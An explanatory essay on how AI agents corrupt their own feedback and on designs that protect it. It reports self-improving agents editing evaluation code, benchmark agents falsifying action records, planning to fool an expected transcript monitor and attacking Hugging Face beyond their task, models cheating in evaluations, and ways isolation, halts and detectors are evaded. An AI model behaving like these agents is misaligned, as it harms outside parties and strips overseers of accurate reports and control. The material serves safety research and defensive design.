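### Agents that rewrite their own evaluation code

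Researchers designed all these experiments to study cheating. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) instead examines records that other researchers published for other purposes. A self-improving agent repeatedly edits its own harness, the program that runs the language model, gives it tools, and often scores and records the results. The system keeps the versions that score best and edits them further.

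Here the slow outer process selects agents by their scores, which are easier to fake than survival or reproduction. A self-improving agent may be able to edit its own score. If an edit raises the score without improving the agent, that version is still more likely to be selected.

Wang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, look for edits that broke the integrity of the process, such as replacing a measured accuracy with a perfect one or leaving out required results. It flagged at least one such edit in the following shares of iterations (rounds of changes).

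| System | Iterations with a flagged edit |
|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% |
| DGM | 63.1% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% |
| AFlow | 18.3% |

In HyperAgents and DGM, some flagged edits from the first ten iterations persisted through 80 to 100 iterations into the final best agent. The final best agents carried an average of 5.2 flagged edits in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM.

The true rates in the first three systems could be well below those in the table, because Luna flags some harmless edits. When the researchers planted known examples among real edits, Luna found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits and Luna wrongly flagged each with a probability of 6.3%, it would flag at least one of them in 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48%, of clean iterations. Ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms than this, because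 the planted harmless edits closely resembled the bad ones.

The definition also ignores intent. A careless edit that mixes up which version produced a result counts the same as one that invents a score. Nearly half of AFlow's flagged edits concerned this kind of record-keeping, and many were probably ordinary bugs, so they are weak evidence that agents seek to tamper. But selection can preserve a bug that inflates scores just as it preserves deliberate tampering, so an agent with write access to its own evaluation can corrupt it without any motive to do so.

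### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined what some of the agents did between 7 and 13 July in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

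OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 95% of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and most of the rest were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything.

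The agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer did not check whether they had used the intended flaw. But they had read the paper that introduced the benchmark, and concluded that the scorer would also check a transcript of their actions and fail anyone who had not used that flaw. They therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive the monitor they expected.

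About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private data. METR had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
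| Shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' attempts. This is partly disputed, since Ozer and colleagues summarise OpenAI's own account as a search for solutions. METR concedes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The difference matters for oversight because studying the scorer is a step towards tampering with it, whereas stealing the answers exploits a leak.

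### What the agents changed

The agents falsified parts of their own records in at least 96 of the transcripts that METR examined, or about 7%, so that the record showed a different command or result from the real one. These cases were all small experiments, and METR found no sign that any agent had erased its earlier actions. The 7% is a share of all the transcripts, though Ozer and colleagues describe it as the success rate of attempts at concealment. Other agents built easier versions of the programs they had to attack, but never got the evaluation to use them.

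The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI says that agents kept breaking into its own systems and had administrator permissions on one group of machines by 19 July. METR did not investigate these later events and could not rule out that the extra access let agents edit the records of their actions.

The agents' behaviour fits the earlier calculation that tampering is most attractive when honest work earns little. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly, so they had almost nothing to lose by tampering. They responded to the possibility of detection by trying to defeat the detector.

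The agents' behaviour fits less well with the idea that each was maximising its own reward. Some agents ended their attempts early so that others could learn how the scorer worked. The organisers often recruited agents that had nearly used up the budget for their task and so had little to lose. One agent agreed while it still had a very large budget, after reasoning that its chance of success might already be close to zero. Agents also freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Many may have been following requests from other agents as if they were instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations, but METR did not test whether this explained their behaviour.

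METR found that some agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and questioned whether the attack was ethical, so the agents were not simply confused about what OpenAI allowed. One refused to take part, and another avoided an action that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines. But such restraint was rare. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in.

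### How far to trust the investigation

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and agreed the list of questions. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also posted *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted companies to give investigators full access and editorial independence, as happens after plane crashes.

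METR's reliance on AI may be a larger problem for the details of its account. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. Copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. The broad account is much better supported than the counts of motives, because Hugging Face and OpenAI also described the break-in.

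The agents were taking a test, so the incident does not show how often agents tamper in everyday use. But nobody designed the test to tempt them into attacking an outside company, and they did real damage. The incident is therefore stronger evidence of what agents will attempt than a constructed experiment would be, though it is weaker evidence of why they attempt it.

### Cheating in other evaluations

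Less dramatic cheating is common in evaluations. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. GPT-5.4 cheated at a rate of 14.1%. The institute counted shortcuts and workarounds as well as forbidden actions, so these figures include reward gaming and are not rates of tampering.

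METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Højmark and colleagues report that the model tried to extract information about a task's hidden tests, and that on one of METR's test set-ups it had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in any public model.

A low rate in such an evaluation might mean only that the model recognised the test. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 had to choose between following the user's wishes and satisfying the grader. It identified the choice as a test, then followed the user's wishes. A model that seeks approval would do well on any cheating test it recognised, even if it cheated elsewhere.

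Even a true cheating rate of 1% would matter for a company that runs many agents, since about 100 of every 10,000 runs would involve cheating. If agents can communicate, one that finds an exploit can also share it with the others. In the attack on Hugging Face, a single agent found working passwords and posted them for the others.

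## Designs that protect the feedback channel

Engineers have several ways to stop an agent from corrupting its own feedback. To compare them, suppose that a coding agent earns an average reward of 0.6 per task when it works honestly and 1.0 when it alters its tests to pass whatever it wrote, a gain of 0.4. Engineers can put the tests out of the agent's reach, change the training so that altering them earns nothing, or penalize the agent for altering them. They can also let the agent report faulty tests, check its work later by other means, or train it not to want to interfere.

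### Isolation

The simplest protection is to keep the tests, the scoring program and the logs on a machine the agent cannot write to. The agent submits its program and receives a score. If the isolation works, an agent that spends the whole task trying to alter the tests earns nothing, which leaves it 0.6 worse off than if it had done the task, instead of 0.4 better off.

Imperfect isolation leaves a small incentive if the agent can try to break in and then go back to work. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability q and takes almost no time. The agent then earns an average of

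q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4q

which is more than 0.6 whenever q is above zero. If q is 5%, trying gains it 0.02 per task. That is very little, but if one of many agents finds a way in and tells the others, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face, q can rise to almost 1 for all of them.

Engineers also have to isolate the right parts of the system. Wang and colleagues audited self-improving agents and found that 59% of the flagged edits in HyperAgents affected the code that evaluates results. In ADAS, the largest share (42%) affected the code that runs the agent, so protecting only the evaluation code would have missed more than half of ADAS's flagged edits.

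OpenAI's recent measures use isolation on a large scale. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents in the July 2026 incident "circumvented controls intended to isolate them". According to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company has since built offline environments with several layers of isolation for training and evaluating its most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the incident showed isolation alone could not contain such models, and that OpenAI now monitors every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes further safeguards for publicly released models.

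A halt mechanism needs isolation too. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any model job in the company's research infrastructure. An agent needs the company's servers to produce each new piece of output. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the servers first check whether the job still has permission to run. If a monitor has told Control Room to stop the job, the servers produce no more output for it, so the halt does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

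If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it works again. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore stop itself, which removes an obvious reason to attack it. The drawback is that a fault in Control Room also stops legitimate work.

Control Room takes up to 35 seconds to stop a job, counted from the decision to stop it. 凤凰网 reports that a monitor can pause a risky job immediately or just raise an alert. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is false before the system halts the job, so an agent might keep working for half an hour after triggering one. eWeek also describes the overhead of OpenAI's new safeguards as substantial. Most of what outsiders know about these measures comes from OpenAI, so it is hard to judge how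 well they work.

Protecting the feedback channel from tampering also prevents the agent from correcting errors in it. If a test expects the wrong answer, the agent cannot fix the test, and training will teach it to write an incorrect program because a correct one loses reward. Chronic pain is the equivalent problem in people, who cannot switch it off even when no injury remains.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

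An agent that plans ahead could score each plan with its current reward function, rather than the one it would have after carrying out the plan. Everitt and colleagues call this current reward function optimisation. Suppose the coding agent considers altering its tests and doing no other work. It predicts the resulting program and scores it with the original tests. The program would fail, so the plan scores 0. Honest work scores 0.6, so altering the tests now scores 0.6 less than honest work, instead of 0.4 more.

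*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) briefly describes a version of the method in which the agent learns a simulation of the world and a model of the reward, then chooses its behaviour entirely inside the simulation. Nothing it does there can change the reward model that scores its plans.

The method requires engineers to control how the agent scores its plans. This is difficult with a language model, which usually has no separate planning component to connect to a chosen reward function.

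The method also fails if the agent can falsify the reward function's input. If the current reward function gives 1 to any results file that records only passes, it also gives 1 to a falsified one. The agent still gains 0.4 by overwriting the file, unless the reward function checks the program itself.

The agent may also resist correction, as the rock-collecting agent did when it avoided the user. Everitt and colleagues consider another agent, which plans as if its reward function will never change. This agent has no reason to prevent a correction or to help with one, and it may begin plans that it abandons after being corrected.

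### Decoupled approval

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action and then receives feedback on that same action. If the action corrupts the feedback, training strengthens the action that caused the corruption. Uesato and colleagues break this link with a method called decoupled approval, which repeats these steps:

1. The agent observes its situation and chooses two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both.
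2. It carries out one of the actions.
3. A supervisor rates the other action, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. Training makes the rated action more or less likely according to the rating. The action that the agent carried out gets no credit.

Suppose the supervisor rates honest work at 0.6 and altering the tests at 0, because altering them doesn't improve the program. Suppose also that altering the tests adds 1.0 to whatever rating the system records at that moment.

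| Action carried out | Action rated | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Honest work | 0.6 |
| Honest work | Altering the tests | 0 |
| Altering the tests | Honest work | 1.6 |
| Altering the tests | Altering the tests | 1.0 |

In ordinary training, the supervisor rates the action the agent carries out, so honest work gets 0.6 and altering the tests gets 1.0. With decoupling, all four combinations of rated and executed action occur. If the agent alters its tests with probability p, the average recorded rating is 0.6 + p for honest work and p for altering the tests. Honest work therefore rates 0.6 higher, whatever the value of p. Tampering still inflates the ratings, but by the same amount for both actions, so training does not favour it.

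The supervisor only has to recognise that altering the tests does not help with the task, not that it is tampering.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, which Uesato and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. Suppose instead that altering the tests raises a rating from 0 to 1.0, but only if the action being rated was itself altering the tests. The average rating for altering the tests is still p, but honest work now gets 0.6 instead of 0.6 + p. Training therefore discourages tampering only if the agent does it less than 60% of the time. An agent that rarely tampers at first should become more honest, but one that usually tampers would do it more. If the corruption always replaces the rating with the same number, the ratings contain no information and no method can learn from them.

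The researchers tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing them. The table shows how often four agents tampered and how many points they really earned.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
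| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so it presumably disturbed them by accident. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the same level, but most of the improvement came from using approval of single actions instead of long-run reward. Decoupling accounted only for the fall from 18% to 6%. Without it, the approval-trained agent tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but did not go looking for them.

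The test conditions favoured the method, because the supervisor was a neural network already trained on the true rewards. A person's ratings would be less accurate, and actions that nobody has carried out are harder to judge. Training also took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

### Approving one step at a time

An agent might prepare for tampering long before it benefits. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that removes the incentive for such plans.

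Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i to increase

rᵢ + βrᵢ₊₁ + β²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and β is the discount factor. MONA trains it to increase only

rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off in the future, but only if the overseer can see why they should.

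Suppose the coding agent can alter its tests in step 1 and writes its program in step 2. Altering the tests raises the reward for step 2 from 0.6 to 1.0. When later rewards count in full, ordinary training credits the extra 0.4 to the alteration. Under MONA, the alteration earns only the overseer's approval. The agent gains nothing if the overseer cannot tell the altered tests from good ones, and it loses if the overseer prefers the originals. It gains only if the altered tests look better to the overseer, so it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

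Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this example. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its programs did well on those tests and badly on a separate, high-quality set.

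With MONA, the agent earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on the separate tests. Both methods used the same ratings, so MONA's better results did not come from a better overseer. The researchers had prompted the model to program badly at the start, to leave room for improvement, so the size of the benefit might differ for a model doing its best.

A simpler experiment varied the training horizon, which is the number of future steps that training takes into account. An agent on a grid had to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. If it blocked the camera, it could push in a second block and score twice. The agent learned to do this when the horizon was many steps long, but not when it was one step. When the approval ratings were poor, a one-step horizon often made the agent fail at its task, and a somewhat longer horizon worked better. Engineers may therefore have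 to choose a horizon long enough for the agent to do its task well but too short for it to learn to tamper.

The approval has to be a prediction rather than a measurement of what happened. In another experiment, an agent summarised loan applications and then decided on them, and was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. When a language model rated the summaries, MONA kept nationality from affecting the decisions. When the researchers instead let a fixed model finish the task and used its result as the rating, nationality affected the decisions again, because the agent could earn approval through a later outcome.

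MONA does not help if cheating takes only one step. If the coding agent can alter its tests and collect the reward in the same step, it still gains 0.4. Engineers can make the steps smaller so that the overseer can judge each one, but a series of small steps can be harmful even if each looks harmless. An OpenAI post about long-running models describes moving from considering single actions to considering whole sequences. Engineers could combine the two approaches by training an agent on single steps and monitoring the whole sequence.

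MONA may also prevent the agent from learning good plans that people do not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In January 2025 the researchers considered MONA unnecessary for existing systems, but recommended it where developers cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all.

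### Making interference costly

Engineers can leave the agent able to alter the tests but make it lose more than it gains by doing so. Clark describes the agent as weighing what it would gain by evading human control against what it would lose. The coding agent gains 0.4, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 0.4 should deter it. This worked for Metoyer's simulated agents, which learned their task once the penalty for each press of the reset button was large enough.

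Most penalties apply only if someone detects the tampering. Suppose that detection has probability d, cancels the reward and adds a penalty F. Altering the tests then earns (1 − d) − dF on average, which is less than the 0.6 for honest work when

d > 0.4 / (1 + F)

If the agent only loses its reward, the chance of detection has to be above 40%. An added penalty of 1 lowers that threshold to 20%, and a penalty of 3 lowers it to 10%.

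Using a very large penalty to make up for poor detection also hurts honest agents, because the auditor will sometimes flag their work by mistake. The most accurate auditor that Wang and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5, found 84% of the bad edits they had planted and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones. If all flagged work lost its reward, an agent would earn an average of 0.16 for altering the tests and 0.54 for honest work, which is already enough of a difference to deter tampering. A further penalty of 3 would reduce the reward for honest work to about 0.26 for little benefit.

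Those rates come from edits by a model that had not learned to avoid the auditor. In the apple-collecting world, Uesato and colleagues penalised an agent whenever a detector flagged tampering. The detector had caught all the tampering by an earlier agent. But the agent trained against it tampered in 84% of episodes, and the detector failed to stop the tampering in 46% of all episodes. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because it can select for misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

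Tampering also brought an unusually large gain in that world, raising returns to roughly 300 times their normal size. The coding agent's reward can never exceed 1.0, so tampering gains it at most 0.4, which a modest penalty can outweigh. Limiting the maximum reward therefore makes deterrence much easier.

Designers can also protect the people who oversee an agent by making them harder to influence. Clark points out that an agent may need to influence only the few people with the power to stop it, which takes much less effort than influencing everyone its actions affect. Requiring several independent reviewers would increase that effort. If misleading one reviewer takes effort worth 0.15 to the agent, misleading three takes effort worth 0.45, which is more than the agent can gain.

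### Letting the agent object

The agent might know that a test is faulty. Suppose the agent fails 40 of every 100 tasks, but in 20 of these its program is correct and the test is wrong. If it can report those tests and reviewers correct the scores, honest work will earn an average of 0.8 per task instead of 0.6. Altering the tests would then gain it only 0.2 more, and the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from 40% to 20%, with no extra penalty.

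The agent can object to a test, but a reviewer decides whether the objection is valid. The test stays in force during the review, and the agent cannot edit the log that records its report. Engineers can also limit the number of reports, much as a lockout interval limits the doses from a pain pump. With a limit of 25 reports per 100 tasks, an agent with an average score of 0.6 could raise it to at most 0.85, even if reviewers accepted every report. A test that many agents report is probably faulty, so the log also helps engineers find bad tests.

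This design depends on reviewers who can tell a bad test from a bad program. If they often accept weak objections, the agent will learn to write persuasive objections instead of good programs. Pain pumps are encouraging evidence that limited control can work, but patients usually want their treatment to succeed. A coding agent may not share its engineers' aims.

Objections to a halt need more caution, because a job that continues during the review might do serious damage. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff, not the agent, can object, and the job stops if staff cannot show in time that the alert is false. It is safer still to let the agent ask for a review only after it has stopped.

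Clark also suggests reducing what an agent loses by being stopped, as well as increasing what it loses by evading control. If the coding agent earns nothing when a monitor halts an honest job by mistake, it loses the 0.6 it usually earns, which gives it a reason to avoid the monitor. Engineers could credit it with 0.6 once a review shows that it did nothing wrong. But if they credited it with more than that, it would have a reason to trigger false alarms.

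### A slower check on outcomes

The tests give the agent quick feedback, but their results may be easy to fake. Engineers can later compare those results with evidence that is harder to fake, such as hidden tests or user bug reports. This later check resembles the slow outer process in Gwern's two-level optimisation.

Engineers can use a slow check to decide which version of the agent to keep, without changing the reward for any task. If they rank versions by reward alone, a version that alters its tests and scores 1.0 beats an honest version that scores 0.6. Suppose that only 10% of the tampering version's programs work, compared with 60% of the honest version's. If the engineers check ten programs from each version and reject any version with fewer than four that work, they will reject the tampering version about 99% of the time and the honest one about 5% of the time.

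Occasional tampering is much harder to find. If a version alters its tests in 1% of tasks, a random sample of ten tasks has about a 10% chance of including at least one such task.

Farquhar and colleagues showed the value of a separate check, since the agent's reward looked excellent until they ran the high-quality tests. Wang and colleagues audited self-improving agents that also had a slow selection process, but some of the agents could edit the scores used for selection, so the process preserved some of the flagged edits.

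A check can also lose its independence through repeated use. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector to decide whether to deploy a system, instead of training the system against it. This is safer only if the developers do not keep retraining until a version passes. If each training run has a 5% chance of producing a version that tampers undetected, ten runs have about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

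Slow checks work best for mistakes that people can undo, because a bug report comes too late if the agent has already deleted a customer's data. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In the long term, OpenAI aims to produce a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. It accepts that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

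### Training agents to support oversight

An agent may have a reason to interfere with its feedback even if it gains no reward. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its own grades to influence whether its developers deploy it. Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA removes an incentive from training but cannot guarantee that the agent will behave well. Companies therefore also try to train models not to want to undermine oversight.

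In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, where safety means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. Anthropic gives safety this priority because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part, but it should not resist oversight through deception or sabotage.

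OpenAI took a related approach in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, now treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Models should serve what people value, and instructions are usually the clearest guide to this. They should do so subject to human oversight and within firm limits that OpenAI sets. A coding agent that followed this guidance would understand that someone who asks it to make the tests pass wants a working program, and would leave the tests unchanged.

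Training of this kind is meant to produce an agent that does not choose by reward alone, but it leaves the rewards at 0.6 for honest work and 1.0 for altering the tests. If later training keeps rewarding tampering, it may undo the effect. Suppose the agent alters its tests in only 1% of attempts, and each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward. Each round of training then multiplies the odds of tampering by 1.0/0.6, or about 1.67. After nine rounds, the agent will alter its tests about half the time. Engineers should therefore remove the reward for tampering even if the agent is honest when training begins.

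Some evidence suggests that good behaviour can carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved test scores but did not help in separate audits.

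This suggests that models learn more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of the right answer. However, a test of fictional dilemmas cannot show what a model would do during a long task with real access to its feedback. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic in December 2026, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A coding agent might therefore refuse to alter its tests when a user asks it to, but still alter them during a difficult task that nobody anticipated.

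A model that reliably accepts correction will also accept bad corrections. Anthropic addresses this in its constitution by asking Claude to support appropriate oversight rather than obey whoever controls it. But the model then has to judge which oversight is appropriate, so a model with poor judgement could reject a correction it needs.

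## How far the comparison between pain and AI oversight holds

An engineer could work out all these designs for protecting feedback without knowing anything about pain. The comparison with pain adds something only if the fourth step of the argument is right and AI systems under correction are like animals in the relevant respect. AI systems clearly differ from animals in several ways, and some of these differences weaken the comparison but strengthen the case for keeping feedback out of an agent's reach. Whether the comparison holds is therefore a separate question from whether feedback should be protected.

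### Who benefits from the signal

Pain mostly protects the one who feels it, while oversight often protects someone else. The earlier model of a worker tempted to finish a harmful job shows how much this matters. He finished it when its value b exceeded δH, the later damage after he had discounted it. Now let a be the share of the damage that an agent cares about, either because it suffers the damage or because it cares about whoever does. The agent finishes the job when

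b > aδH

The worker cares about all the damage to his own hand, so a is 1. If H is 30 and δ is 0.2, he wrongly finishes jobs worth between 6 and 30. A coding agent that cares about only a tenth of the harm to its users wrongly finishes jobs worth between 0.6 and 30. The agent would therefore need a penalty of 29.4, compared with 24 for the worker.

The worker may also welcome the penalty. Brand's patients turned their shocks back on, presumably because they wanted to keep their hands. An agent that cares little about the harm has no such reason to restore its feedback. This difference weakens the comparison with pain but increases the need to protect the agent's feedback.

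People also face oversight that serves others. An auditor protects a company's investors, and the company cannot write its own audit. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions do not constrain AI systems, and that the systems' speed, scale and opacity make them hard to supervise. Audits may be a better model than pain for oversight that serves other people, but they would need considerable adaptation because they rely partly on auditors keeping up with the work and on offenders fearing prison.

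### Interrupting and teaching

Pain makes someone drop a hot pan and teaches them to handle the next one differently. AI engineers usually divide these two jobs between separate mechanisms. A training reward changes a model only through updates, and a model in use may receive no reward at all. A monitor can stop a harmful action immediately, but the model learns nothing from this unless someone uses a record of the incident in later training.

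The monitor and the reward can therefore fail separately. An agent that disables its monitor after training escapes interruption, but its habits stay the same. An agent that corrupts its reward during training can acquire bad habits that persist after engineers repair the reward. Pain both interrupts and teaches, so a burnt person who switched it off would lose both functions.

The division is less sharp for a language model that can read its test results while it works. If a test fails, the model can change its next attempt without a parameter update. This is faster than training, but the model can still ignore the result, as Brand's patients ignored their warnings. Engineers who want the immediate force of pain need a monitor that can block the model's actions.

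### A long record against weak opponents

Natural selection has tested pain over vast numbers of lives, whereas oversight of AI agents is only a few years old. Engineers can run many trials quickly, but even a large number of clean results leaves room for rare failures. If n independent trials produce no failure, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below

3 / n

After 30,000 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, or 100 per million tasks. The trials are also weaker evidence about a new model, or about situations unlike the test.

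Unlike natural selection, engineers can find out why a single failure happened and fix the cause, and they can attack their own safeguards before an agent does.

More importantly, pain evolved under little pressure to withstand animals trying to get around it, because they had few tools for reaching their own nerves. A coding agent can write code, and much of its feedback channel is made of code. Pain's long evolutionary history therefore provides little evidence that a feedback channel can withstand a capable attacker. Cases of people with artificial switches, such as Portenoy's patient with her stimulator, are more informative.

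### Damage and approval

A burn hurts whether or not anybody sees it, but an AI system trained on human approval gets a low score for misconduct only if someone notices. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that a penalty for lying is therefore indistinguishable to the system from a penalty for getting caught lying. He expects sufficiently capable systems to learn to avoid getting caught.

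Suppose that an agent gains 0.4 from breaking a rule if nobody notices and loses 1 if somebody does. If overseers catch 90% of violations and the agent cannot predict which ones, it loses an average of 0.86 per violation (0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 1) and should learn to follow the rule. But if better judgement lets it recognise the 10% of cases that overseers will miss, it can break the rule only in those cases and gain an average of 0.04 per opportunity.

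Developers could plant false opportunities to misbehave, known as honeypots, and penalise an agent that takes them. Byrnes thinks this teaches the agent to recognise traps rather than to give up its aim. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes but would still leave if the guards were gone and the door was open.

However, a commenter on Byrnes's post argues that oversight can prevent this without being perfect, as long as the agent in training cannot systematically exploit it. Rewards also usually cover a limited period, so a plan that succeeds much later may never be rewarded. Byrnes replies that he is describing what an AI would want to do if it were sure of escaping detection, and does not claim that it would get the chance. In the example, gains averaging 0.04 might also be too small or too rare for training to reinforce. The pressure on an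 agent to hide its aims is real, but the argument does not establish that training will always produce an agent that does so.

Byrnes thinks better rewards might depend partly on what an agent is thinking, as he believes human social instincts do. Another commenter points out that an agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity too. AI oversight is weaker than pain in this respect because, although pain is also sometimes wrong, a person can't stop a burn from hurting by fooling an observer.

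### Byrnes's two-part brain

Byrnes also makes a more direct comparison with biology. *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* describes his series on how to safely use a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns and thinks in ways similar to the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his account of the brain a remarkable synthesis of the research literature.

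Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain. It starts with almost no useful knowledge and learns during life. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes largely fix how it works. It supplies basic drives such as hunger and pain avoidance.

Suppose someone considers picking up a pan. In Byrnes's model, the process works like this:

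1. The learning part produces the thought of picking up the pan.
2. Circuits trained by past experience predict what signals will follow, such as pain or the taste of food.
3. The steering part combines these predictions with its own information and judges the thought good or bad. A good thought persists and can guide action, while a bad one gives way to another.
4. If the pan burns the person, the steering part overrides the earlier judgement, and the predicting circuits learn from the error.

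The steering part also has its own senses. A mouse's brainstem can detect an expanding dark shape overhead and make the mouse run, without waiting for the cortex to identify a bird. Byrnes explains that genes cannot specify which neurons in the cortex will represent birds, because the cortex learns this. Engineers face a similar problem if a monitor relies on concepts inside the agent it is watching. A separate source of information would be safer, but fraud is harder to recognise with a simple detector than heat or a looming shape.

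Byrnes argues that the learning part has no direct control over how experience changes its preferences, only some indirect influence. For example, he can make himself cry by imagining kittens shivering in the rain, and someone who hates an activity might learn to like it through careful effort. A person could also choose surgery on their own steering part, and the steering part might approve the plan without understanding it. An AI with access to its own software could change its preferences much more easily.

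This suggests a reason for separation that does not depend on natural selection. One part of such a system looks for highly rated plans, while another learns to rate them. If the first part could freely change the second to raise its ratings, it would set every rating to the maximum. The ratings would then no longer distinguish good plans from bad ones, so an engineer would have to prevent such changes.

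Much of Byrnes's model is his own hypothesis rather than settled neuroscience, and it fits current language models only loosely. Nausea can immediately make even planning to eat cake unattractive, but changing a language model's reward function has no effect until further training. During use, a language model's closest equivalent to the steering part is probably an external monitor, which can block an action but does not change the model's goals.

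### Doubts about lessons from evolution

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) rejects a different comparison between evolution and AI. The sharp left turn is a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities, after which existing methods of controlling AI systems would fail. People who predict it cite the rapid rise of human civilisation as a precedent. Pope argues that the human leap had a specific cause that AI development does not share.

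Before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one per generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning passes to the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers do not discard a learner after a billion steps to make one small change to the next. Pope concludes that once we know why something happened in evolution, and that the cause is absent from AI, the evolutionary case is not evidence about AI.

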